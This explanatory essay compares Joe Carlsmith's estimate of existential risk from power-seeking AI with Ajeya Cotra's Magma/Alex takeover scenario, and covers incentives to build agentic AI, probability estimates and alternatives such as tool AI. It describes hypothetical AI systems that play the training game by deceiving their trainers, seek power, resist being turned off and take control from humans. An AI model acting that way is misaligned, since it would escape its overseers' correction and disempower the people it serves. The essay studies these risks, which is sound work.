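# Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra on the incentives to build agentic, strategically aware AI

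## What did Carlsmith and Cotra argue, and what kind of AI did they mean?

Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who research the risks of advanced AI, each published a long argument about AI systems that make plans and know enough about the world to understand why power would be useful. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One step in his argument is that developers will have strong incentives to build them. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra argued that the most straightforward way of training very powerful AI would probably end with AI systems taking control from humans, unless developers took precautions specifically against that danger.

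Carlsmith and Cotra both worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, joined in 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs about AI behind its grants. He left in October 2025, as he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), and now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution, a document describing how its Claude models should behave. Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on threat modelling and risk assessment for loss of control, according to METR's page *Ajeya Cotra*.

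Their arguments touch on three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI of this kind is worth building, that training will produce it, and that it will have dangerous long-term aims. Someone can accept that AI that plans would be worth a lot of money and still doubt that it would have aims beyond its assigned task. How far each author is committed to each claim depends on the kind of AI they meant.

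### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith writes about systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, and calls them APS systems for short (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system has to automate the tasks more or less completely, though it may consist of many smaller systems working together. He deliberately set this bar lower than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he accepts that some systems that meet it might not be threatening, even in large numbers.

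Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person has some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses actions whose outcomes rate well by their own criteria. Carlsmith requires only that a machine's internal workings be close enough to this process for the description to predict the machine's behaviour, not that they follow it literally.

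By that standard, MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, is an agentic planner. The Go program AlphaGo also qualifies, and as far as Carlsmith could tell, various self-driving cars do too. Thermostats and forest fires do not, even though both tend to bring about a particular result. He left some cases open, such as AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It executes complex strategies over long games, but he could not say whether it does anything close to representing their long-term consequences.

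A user can give a language model like GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor of 2020, the opening words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", and the model will continue with a plan. This does not make it a planner on Carlsmith's definition, because a planner chooses its outputs to promote its objectives, and a model that merely writes out a plan has not chosen the words for their effects. He adds that a text predictor could be doing something like agentic planning internally while it generates text, and that the text need not reveal this, so an observer who sees only the output may be unable to tell whether the model is planning.

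In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith later separated the capability for agentic planning from behaviour that planning drives. A language model might be able to make good plans without any planning process determining what it writes on a given occasion, just as people who can plan often act without doing so.

A planner is strategically aware if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether those models would let the system answer questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the Go board, and he thinks self-driving cars fail too. A language model with an excellent grasp of politics would count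 as strategically aware only if it used that knowledge to make its own plans.

Carlsmith does not require an APS system to have long-term objectives, simple ones, or the same ones in all circumstances. A system can qualify even if it plans only when someone gives it a task and stops when the task is over. It need not be a single system, since several components that do not plan individually may plan in combination. It also need not maximise expected utility, modify itself or keep learning after training. A system that can only answer questions may count too.

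Because the definition requires so little, the claim about incentives is easier to defend. People only have to want AI that plans well with a realistic picture of the world, not AI with ambitions for the distant future. But the loose definition makes a later step of the argument harder, because a system can meet it fully and have no reason to seize power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* therefore treats a long enough time horizon as a separate condition. For example, if an AI has five minutes to fetch someone a coffee and taking over the world would take longer, a takeover does not help it fetch the coffee.

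### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070, and he states each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. In plain words:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
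4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (he suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage between them).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise and multiplied them, which gave about 5% in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

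Premise 2 of Carlsmith's argument concerns incentives. He assumes there will be strong incentives to automate powerful tasks in general, but he is unsure whether those incentives extend to systems that plan and are strategically aware, since other kinds of AI might do those tasks.

Premise 2 is about the pressures on developers, and it could be true even if developers resisted them. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering problems, so it could also be true if nobody had built an APS system. Only premise 4, which is about "deployed" systems, assumes that people have built them. No separate premise covers the step from having a reason to build these systems to actually building them. Carlsmith includes that step in his estimate for premise 4. He thinks that if the incentives are strong, and the dangerous versions are easier to make and still tempting, people are probably building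 them. A reader who expects laws or fear of the consequences to stop developers can accept premise 2 and dispute his estimate for premise 4.

Strong incentives are not strictly necessary for a catastrophe. Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that someone might build and deploy a dangerous APS system without them, for instance out of scientific curiosity. This is one of his reasons for calling an estimate based on the six premises a lower bound. Premise 2 also does not require the systems to be dangerous. An APS system that pursued its designers' aims in ways they accepted would satisfy it, and unintended power-seeking first appears in premise 3.

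### Cotra's Magma and Alex

Cotra starts later, with a company that has already decided to build transformative AI, which she defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in scientific and technological research. In her hypothetical scenario, the company, Magma, trains a single neural network, Alex, to do everything a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer, including reading, sending emails, writing code, using engineering software and training other AI models. For simplicity, Cotra assumes that Alex takes in an image of the screen and outputs keystrokes.

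Magma trains Alex with a method that Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate what a person would do after a given series of observations, until it can use a computer roughly as people do. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Each episode of this training is one complete attempt at a task and takes many steps. The training pushes Alex to maximise the sum of its future rewards up to the end of the episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less.

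The tasks include mathematics puzzles, games, software, answering questions and business advice. Human judgement is central to the rewards but not their only source. For a game, the evaluators may simply use the score. For business advice, the reward might depend partly on how sensible the evaluators find the ideas and partly on the results when people act on them. Cotra compares this to a boss who ultimately judges an employee's performance, but does so mostly by looking at sales figures.

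Cotra calls this version of HFDT the "baseline" because developers were already using every part of it when she wrote. Next-word prediction had produced GPT-3, AlphaStar had begun by imitating people, and reinforcement learning from human feedback had taught models to follow instructions. Alex would be a larger model, trained on better data and on harder, more varied tasks. Cotra leaves out methods that had not yet produced leading models, such as feedback on a model's internal computation and advanced schemes for helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Those methods might be safer, but she wants to know what happens without them.

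Her argument rests on three assumptions, to which she gives names:

- *Racing forward.* AI companies try aggressively to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the models could defeat all of humanity if they were so inclined.
- *HFDT scales far.* Larger models, trained by the same basic method on more and harder tasks, eventually advance frontier research on their own and continue to improve after that.
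- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard to make models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic and obvious measures against a takeover.

Cotra finds it plausible that HFDT scales far, but does not defend this assumption. She also assumes racing forward and naive safety effort, "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussion, so that people can first agree on what would happen without special precautions and then ask which precautions would help. The objection that real companies will be more careful than Magma therefore does not refute her argument, because it rejects one of her assumptions. However, she warns that competition could make the assumptions of racing forward and naive safety effort accurate in practice.

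In Cotra's story, Magma trains Alex from scratch in a laboratory, then releases many copies into a world that AI has not yet changed much. She thought it more likely that progress would be slower, that different models would specialise, and that companies would keep training their models through years of use, with no real line between the laboratory and the world outside. She chose the simpler story because it is easier to explain, and believes that its conclusions mostly carry over, though she asserts this more than she argues for it. The main exception she allows is that a slower world might contain models almost as capable as Alex, which could help to supervise it, but she doubts that this would be easy to turn into a workable strategy.

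Cotra largely assumes that Alex can plan, though she gives reasons to expect it. A company that is racing forward would want a model that finds creative ways to reach difficult, open-ended goals, and would include tasks designed to encourage long-range planning. Her main aim is to work out what such a planner would do. She argues that Alex would come to understand its own training, would play the training game (knowingly act so as to earn the highest reward, even against its trainers' intentions), and would try to take over once humans had lost control of events. She concludes that if all three assumptions hold, a takeover is more likely than not. She calls this a "narrow, but strong, claim" and adds that she is not confident even of that.

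Alex would count as an APS system, but Carlsmith's definition is broader. Alex is a single general-purpose model that can plan for long-term goals across most fields. The definition also covers systems that plan only for the length of one request and collections of narrow components. We may learn little about these other systems from evidence about models like Alex.

### Strategic and situational awareness

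Carlsmith and Cotra also use different terms for what their AI knows. Carlsmith's term, strategic awareness, is about power and requires the system to use what it knows in its plans. Cotra writes of situational awareness, a cluster of skills. A system with these skills can, among other things, make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, and understand the outside forces that shaped it and the actors who may have power over it. For Alex, this means knowing that it is a machine learning model, how Magma trains it, and what the people who rate its work are like.

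Cotra places situational awareness on a spectrum. Computer-controlled characters in video games have none. GPT-3 could state that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but it used such facts so inconsistently that she credits it with very little. A dog that steals food only when nobody is looking has more, and schoolchildren have still more. Alex would have more than any of these, like a university student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect marks.

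A system could in principle be strong in one kind of awareness and weak in the other. It might understand power well enough to plan a company's takeover of a rival without knowing that it was itself in training. Another might know exactly how its evaluators assign scores but never consider, when planning, what it could do with more computing power. The two notions overlap, since a system needs some knowledge of itself to answer Carlsmith's question about being turned off. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's strategic awareness with the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in deployment, but this leaves out the part about power.

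Carlsmith has used both "strategic awareness" and "situational awareness". *Scheming AIs* (2023), his report on whether AI might fake good behaviour during training, defines situational awareness as a model's understanding that it is in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the world. The difference matters when asking what developers have reason to build. A company that wants AI to pursue business strategy has an obvious use for strategic awareness. But a model needs to know the details of its training process to play the training game, which no company wants it to do.

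| | Carlsmith | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that seeks power in unintended ways? | What happens if companies scale up the most straightforward training method with only basic precautions against takeover? |
| Assumptions | Strong incentives to automate powerful tasks in general; each premise also supposes the earlier ones | Racing forward; HFDT scales far; naive safety effort; the result is a competent, creative planner |
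| Argued for | Strong incentives to build APS systems, and a substantial chance that some of them seek power and disempower humanity | The planner understands its training, plays the training game, and tries to take control when human control weakens |
| Form of the conclusion | A probability, the product of six estimates | A conditional: if the assumptions hold, takeover is more likely than not |

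## Why does Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives at 80%?

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect strong incentives to build APS systems in particular, and not only to automate in general: planning and strategic awareness are useful, the available training techniques may favour systems that have them, and they may appear as byproducts of making systems more sophisticated. He adds that companies might prefer other kinds of AI because of the dangers of APS systems or out of moral concern for the systems themselves, but he doubts that everyone would take these considerations equally seriously.

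### What counts as an incentive

Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" broadly. If people will pay a lot for tables, and the only or cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, a company can have an incentive to build APS systems without wanting AI that plans, because the cheapest AI that can do the job it wants done may be one that plans.

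This definition does not clearly separate the claim that such AI is worth building from the claim that training will produce it. Carlsmith counts planning that emerges unintentionally in a text predictor as support for premise 2, provided that people have strong reasons to build the text predictor. A critic who argues that customers do not want planners has therefore addressed only the argument that such AI is useful.

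### Usefulness

Many of the tasks people would like to give AI involve bringing about a particular result in a complicated setting. Carlsmith's examples include creating and selling a profitable product, running a successful scientific experiment, and achieving a political or military goal. Trial and error is often too slow or too costly for such tasks, since a company cannot launch the same product a thousand times to see what works. A planner can instead work out in advance where different actions would lead. Planning also helps with subtasks such as gathering information, dealing with the people involved, and allocating resources.

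Strategic awareness is useful for similar reasons. A system that works among people has to understand what is going on and how it could achieve its objective. A business or army that wanted AI to help it outmanoeuvre a rival would want the AI to recognise sources of real-world power and know how to use them.

Carlsmith applies the argument both to AI that acts directly in the world, for example through a robot body or without human oversight, and to AI that only makes predictions or suggests designs and leaves people to decide what to do with them. Even the second kind could do its job better by planning which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

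### Available techniques

Even if a task does not require planning, using a planner might be the most efficient way to automate it. Many useful tasks, perhaps most, come with little training data. For these, developers might do better with one system that learns new tasks from very little data than with a separate system for each task. Carlsmith can imagine that the best way to build such a system is to train an agentic planner with a broad understanding of the world, for instance by reinforcement learning in an environment it shares with other AI agents. Developers would then train it further, or fine-tune it, on particular jobs. He thought GPT-3, which learned from a large body of general text before any fine-tuning, might be an early sign of this pattern.

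Carlsmith is more definite about strategic awareness. Developers were already training models on huge amounts of internet text, which gives them information about the world, and he thinks this method is badly suited to keeping a model ignorant of its strategic situation.

### Byproducts of sophistication

Planning and strategic awareness might also develop when nobody is aiming for them. Carlsmith's main example is that training a model to predict text very well could produce one that plans internally. In a footnote he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from AI. Yudkowsky compares this to natural selection, which favoured only reproduction but eventually produced humans, who plan.

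A system might also work out strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless to the people who supplied it. Or several components that do not plan might interact in ways their designers did not expect and together behave like an agent.

### The weight on usefulness, and the remaining 20%

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He writes that he would be substantially reassured if it turned out that APS systems were not uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done. He can imagine the scenario in the argument from techniques but does not claim to expect it. The argument from byproducts partly depends on usefulness, because he thinks planning is more likely to develop unintentionally the more it helps a system perform.

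But the argument from usefulness relies on intuitions about what a task requires, and Carlsmith thinks these have a poor record. People have often inferred that AI will need a capability because humans use it for the same task. This inference is weak because different pressures shape AI and human minds. In 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3, or the StarCraft program AlphaStar, did any high-level planning, though one might have expected writing complex code or playing StarCraft to require it. Self-driving cars also managed with little of the broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected driving to take.

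Driving is the best of these examples because the capability was mostly missing there. Code and StarCraft are weaker evidence, since those systems may have been planning. Still, they show that doing well at a task that seems to need planning does not prove that a system plans.

Carlsmith reserves the remaining 20% mainly for the possibility that combining planning with strategic awareness is not that useful or necessary for many tasks, even ones that seem to require it. Systems without the combination would then do practically all the work.

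### How much the premise matters to the total

These are the figures behind Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, each conditional on the earlier premises.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
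| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is his own forecast of AI progress. It is close to the result of a model Cotra published in 2020, which put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65%. He assigned 40% to premise 3 because he found it hard to judge how difficult it would be to make a system safe enough in the situations it would actually encounter, as opposed to every possible situation. He assigned 65% to premise 4 because, if the dangerous systems are easier to build and still tempting, he expects less responsible developers to use them and others to feel pressure to follow. He assigned 40% to premise 5 because a trillion dollars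 of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

If we set premise 2 to 100% and leave the other figures alone, the total rises from 5.1% to about 6.4%. With premises 1 and 2 both at 100%, it is about 9.9%. Setting either premise 3 or premise 5 alone to 100% would raise it to about 12.8%. Little of Carlsmith's doubt about catastrophe therefore comes from the incentives premise. Someone who is certain that companies will want APS systems, but otherwise agrees with him, should still think such a catastrophe by 2070 is unlikely.

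But incentives also affect his estimates for later premises. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, none of them about incentives. The premises are that APS systems will become possible (65%), that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones will cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He lowers his estimate for the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35% because he no longer assumes strong incentives. Without such incentives, he thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

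If the chance of strong incentives is 80%, and the difficulty premise has a probability of 40% when they exist and 35% overall, then its probability is about 15% when they do not exist (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). The inputs are rounded guesses, so the 15% is only approximate. Still, Carlsmith seems to think strong incentives more than double the chance that dangerous systems will be both easier to build and tempting to use.

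He warned readers not to take any of the figures too seriously. When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. He said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that do not fit all six premises.

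Carlsmith gave no new figures for the premises when he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Certainty about premises 1 and 2 would have raised it to only 9.9%, so he must have become more worried about the later premises, or about catastrophes that do not fit the six premises.

### Does multiplying the premises bias the result?

Some critics think that multiplying a long series of probabilities tends to produce too low a number, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. Six premises at 90% each give only 53%. It is also hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises are true. If developers have built dangerous systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage, whatever went wrong probably makes further failures more likely, and a forecaster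 may not adjust enough for this. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

Carlsmith accepts all three points, but he replies that a shorter argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can have the opposite fault of hiding how many separate things have to go wrong. A possible bias in one method does not show that another is better, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He wrote the three-premise version partly as a check, along with versions that ask for the probability that things will go well. He got about the same answer from all of them, but admits that this is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make the numbers consistent.

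Yudkowsky later applied the objection to premise 2. In a comment on the post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he derided Carlsmith's 5% estimate for involving "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this was false, because strong incentives are not the same as anyone trying, and an APS system is much more specific than "agentic AI". The commenter agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, but would have put premise 2 at only about 90%.

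Someone else in the discussion offered to bet against even that figure, and suggested annual spending of more than a billion dollars on building such systems as a reasonable test. The commenter who had said 90% was thinking of a much larger sum, and was allowing for the chance that some other kind of AI would be more competitive by the time APS systems were possible. The report gives little indication of how large an incentive must be to count as strong, so people can agree about how much companies will spend and still give premise 2 different probabilities. Replacing Carlsmith's 80% with certainty adds only 1.3 percentage points to his total of 5%, so if that total was far too low, most of the error must be in other premises or in the method.

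### What reviewers and superforecasters thought

Of the twelve reviewers of the report who gave their own probabilities, eleven gave one for premise 2, the incentives premise. Their median was 80%, the same as Carlsmith's. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both forecast AI progress, chose 90%. Four reviewers chose 80%, the philosopher Ben Levinstein chose 65%, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda and two anonymous reviewers chose 50%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure, 20%, and wanted Carlsmith to be clearer about what agentic planning is and how much strategic awareness an APS system needs. The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares, left out the incentives premise, much as Carlsmith's shorter argument does, and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%.

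Reviewers' views of the incentives did not predict their overall risk estimates well. The four who agreed with Carlsmith's 80% all gave overall estimates below his, from 0.4% to 3.5%. Nanda thought strong incentives much less likely than Carlsmith did, but put the overall risk at 9%. Thorstad gave strong incentives only a 20% chance, which would produce a total of about 1.3% if combined with Carlsmith's other figures. His actual total was 0.00002%, mostly because he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%.

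Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, later assessed the same premises. Open Philanthropy funded the work through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. As Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), the forecasters first completed a survey alone, very similar to the one the earlier reviewers had used. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers, and reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. The results are the medians of the forecasters' last forecasts.

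The superforecasters put premise 2 at 90% and premise 1 at 80%, both higher than Carlsmith's figures. They therefore put the chance that APS systems would be both possible and strongly incentivised at 72%, compared with his 52%. They were also more confident than he was about premise 3 (58%). But they gave only 25% to premise 4, 5% to premise 5 and 40% to premise 6, so their overall estimate was 1%, compared with his 5%.

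Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, well below the 1% they gave for all the premises together. We would expect this gap if multiplying premises makes estimates too low. However, a group's median overall estimate can differ from the product of its medians for each premise even when every member is consistent, so the gap does not prove that multiplying makes estimates too low.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He was especially unwilling to defer to them on premise 6, because he sees whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe as largely an ethical question. None of this disagreement comes from doubt that developers will have strong incentives, since the superforecasters were more confident of that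 than he was.

### Carlsmith's later statements

In March 2023 Carlsmith announced an edited version of the report in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He prepared it for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. It is less than half as long as the original and is separate from the three-premise argument in the original's appendix. In November 2025, when he moved to Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He did not limit this estimate to the period before 2070 or to catastrophes that fit the six premises, so it is not directly comparable with his earlier ones. He did not give a new estimate of the chance of strong incentives.

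Carlsmith returned to the substance of premise 2 earlier in 2025, in an essay about when AI systems might seek power. He calls agents that meet the planning and motivation conditions for dangerous power-seeking, or similar conditions, "the default path forward". He argues that companies are trying to build AI that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a business, and that good AI employees of this kind would have to make plans, carry them out coherently and care about the results. He thinks existing AI agents already do these things, at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to say whether they consider plans for seizing power, or whether their objectives reach far enough into the future to make such plans worthwhile. He also repeats the argument from byproducts.

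The essay uses "incentive" differently from the 2021 report, to mean that an AI system would have good reason to seize power from humans, given its options and everything it wants. Carlsmith finds it much less clear whether AI systems will have this incentive than whether companies will build capable planners, and says that some earlier work, including his 2021 report, did not examine the question closely enough. An AI might see some use in having more power and still decide not to try to take it, because it is satisfied with the alternative, objects to what it would have to do, or fears the consequences of failure.

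## Could AI without these properties do the same work?

Carlsmith bases his 80% estimate mainly on how useful planning and strategic awareness seem to be. The estimate would be too high if systems without them could do most of the valuable work, and he gives five reasons to think they might.

### Reasons to expect other kinds of AI

Carlsmith writes that many tasks, such as translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond, seem to need neither property, at least at the performance levels of 2021. Perhaps most of the tasks that bring real power are like this too.

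Specialised systems may also do better work. A phone's torch and camera are worse than the best dedicated ones because the phone has to do many things. Employers divide labour among people, and developers can tailor an AI system to one job far more thoroughly than an employer can tailor a worker. A system that does one job in a factory also has less use for a broad picture of the world. But most people still carry a phone, and general AI systems may also be more convenient. A factory that changes its product would have to replace its specialised robots, and someone with separate assistants for email, scheduling and travel has to coordinate them. If the assistants are coordinated well enough, together they may act like one general agent.

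Carlsmith's third reason is that most AI systems in 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. This was partly because nobody knew how to build systems with both, but it might also have been a sign of which kinds of AI would be in economic demand.

The other two reasons are the danger of APS systems and the possibility that planning and strategic awareness come with whatever makes a being matter morally. Carlsmith expects that the economy will contain many other kinds of AI system alongside any APS systems. These other systems could help people manage dangerous APS systems, although a highly automated economy might also be easier for a hostile AI to use.

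### A chief executive in four parts

Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. Carlsmith imagines doing this with four modules:

1. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
2. One produces plans that the earnings module predicts will do well.
3. One predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
4. One breaks a plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

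Together, the modules choose plans for their predicted effects and carry them out, which is agentic planning, even though none of them needs to be trying to maximise the company's earnings within the law. The earnings module holds a lot of information about consequences but does not choose anything. The module that writes plans does not carry them out, and on Carlsmith's definition writing a plan is not the same as planning. The whole system can also be strategically aware, because good earnings predictions have to reflect what happens when the company gains influence over its customers, rivals or regulators.

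This differs from the case where planning arises as an accidental byproduct, because the company designed the system to plan. It also means that building AI out of narrow parts may be a way of building an APS system rather than an alternative to it.

Splitting a system into separate parts lets people do some of the work. Real judges could replace the module that predicts their verdicts, or a manager could approve each plan. Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check, and it might leave less of the economy to fully automated APS systems. But it only helps if the person's decisions affect the outcome, which they don't if a manager approves every plan.

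Keeping people in a process limits its speed. Gwern Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up one part of a process, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that Carlsmith cites. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. Competitors who remove the overseer do not face that limit.

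Human help can also lead to mistakes. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and players picked among them, and their choices still added a lot. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is well suited to automation, though, because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and people may disagree about what counts as success.

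### Services in place of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He accepts that competition will push them to automate tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where a fast response is crucial. Strategic decisions allow more time. The United States, for example, has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for a very fast counterstrike. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could pick one. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, since they would gain little and risk a great deal by giving it up.

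This argument is part of a broader view that Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. They also need a way to develop new services as demand arises. Drexler thinks that many task-focused systems could provide this by gradually automating AI research. A single self-improving agent that could do everything would need the same functions, but they would be hidden inside it. Developers can test separate components, reuse those that work, and have competing systems look for faults in one another's proposals.

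In engineering design, for example, one component might talk to customers about what they want, and another might turn their wishes into technical specifications. Others would generate designs, simulate them and score the results, and people and AI systems would screen the best designs before anyone builds them. Drexler points out that human oversight does not hinder this work, because finding out what people want is part of the job.

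Drexler's conclusion that general AI agents offer "no compelling value" conflicts with Carlsmith's premise less than it seems to. Drexler means agents that modify themselves and tend to pursue their own goals in the world. An APS system need not do either, and Carlsmith says in a footnote that many of Drexler's arguments are about a kind of agent that Carlsmith is not discussing. Drexler's services also include agents with stable, limited tasks, and an agent whose task was to plan a military campaign could easily be an APS system.

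Drexler, for his part, concedes that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thinks people will probably build general agents anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to. The main remaining disagreement is whether people will let AI choose strategies as well as carry them out. Carlsmith expects growing pressure to do so as AI becomes faster and more sophisticated than the people supervising it.

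### Tools that only answer questions

Another alternative is AI that gives information and leaves all action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called this "tool AI" and used Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, whereas an agent would also drive the car.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed a more ambitious version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their conclusions to keep the system from becoming overconfident in one theory when several fit the evidence. It would be designed to explain the world rather than to imitate people, please them or act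 on its own.

Bengio and his co-authors suggest that such a system could help human scientists, including those who work on AI safety. It could also act as a guardrail for agents, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high. This second use assumes that somebody has built agents despite the danger. They wrote the proposal because leading AI companies were increasingly trying to build general agents. Their proposal gives developers a safer option, but developers may still have strong incentives to build agents.

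Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete non-agentic AI. The first is economic. People want results, and information is usually just a step towards them. A driver wants to arrive, and an investor wants profit more than a good tip. Branwen accepts that law, unusual situations and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

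The second is that the ability to choose actions makes a system better at learning and reasoning. It can decide which data to study, how long to think about a problem, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that checks its results along the way can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Branwen adds a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match a tool where action is useless and do better where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

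The economic argument is the more convincing of the two. Branwen counts many things as actions, including a neural network giving more weight to some parts of its input than to others. This falls far short of planning with a model of the world, let alone a model of power. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text that they did not select, which suggests that a system can become very knowledgeable with little agency in its training.

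But a knowledgeable tool is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have a program take that action, report the result and ask again. To keep a Scientist AI from becoming part of an agent, everyone with access would have to avoid doing this, or its developers would have to stop them.

### How strong is the pressure towards goals?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that there is some economic pressure towards goal-directed AI, because a system that can take an objective and work out what to do saves its user from having to. But she questions how far this pressure goes, since there are degrees of goal-directedness. A perfect utility maximiser, which always does whatever best promotes its goal, is at one extreme, and a thermostat is near the other. Systems she calls "weak pseudo-agents" are in between.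 They make a result much more likely but do not look for every possible way to bring it about.

Grace imagines a house-cleaning robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. It would have no tendency to change itself to pursue its goal more consistently.

Grace also sees incentives against going further. If strong maximisers tend to cause great harm when their goals are slightly wrong, weaker ones should cause smaller but still annoying problems, and customers will avoid them. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the market to settle on AI that does much of what its users want without too many side effects. She thinks this AI will probably still be more agentic than is best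 for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than its users.

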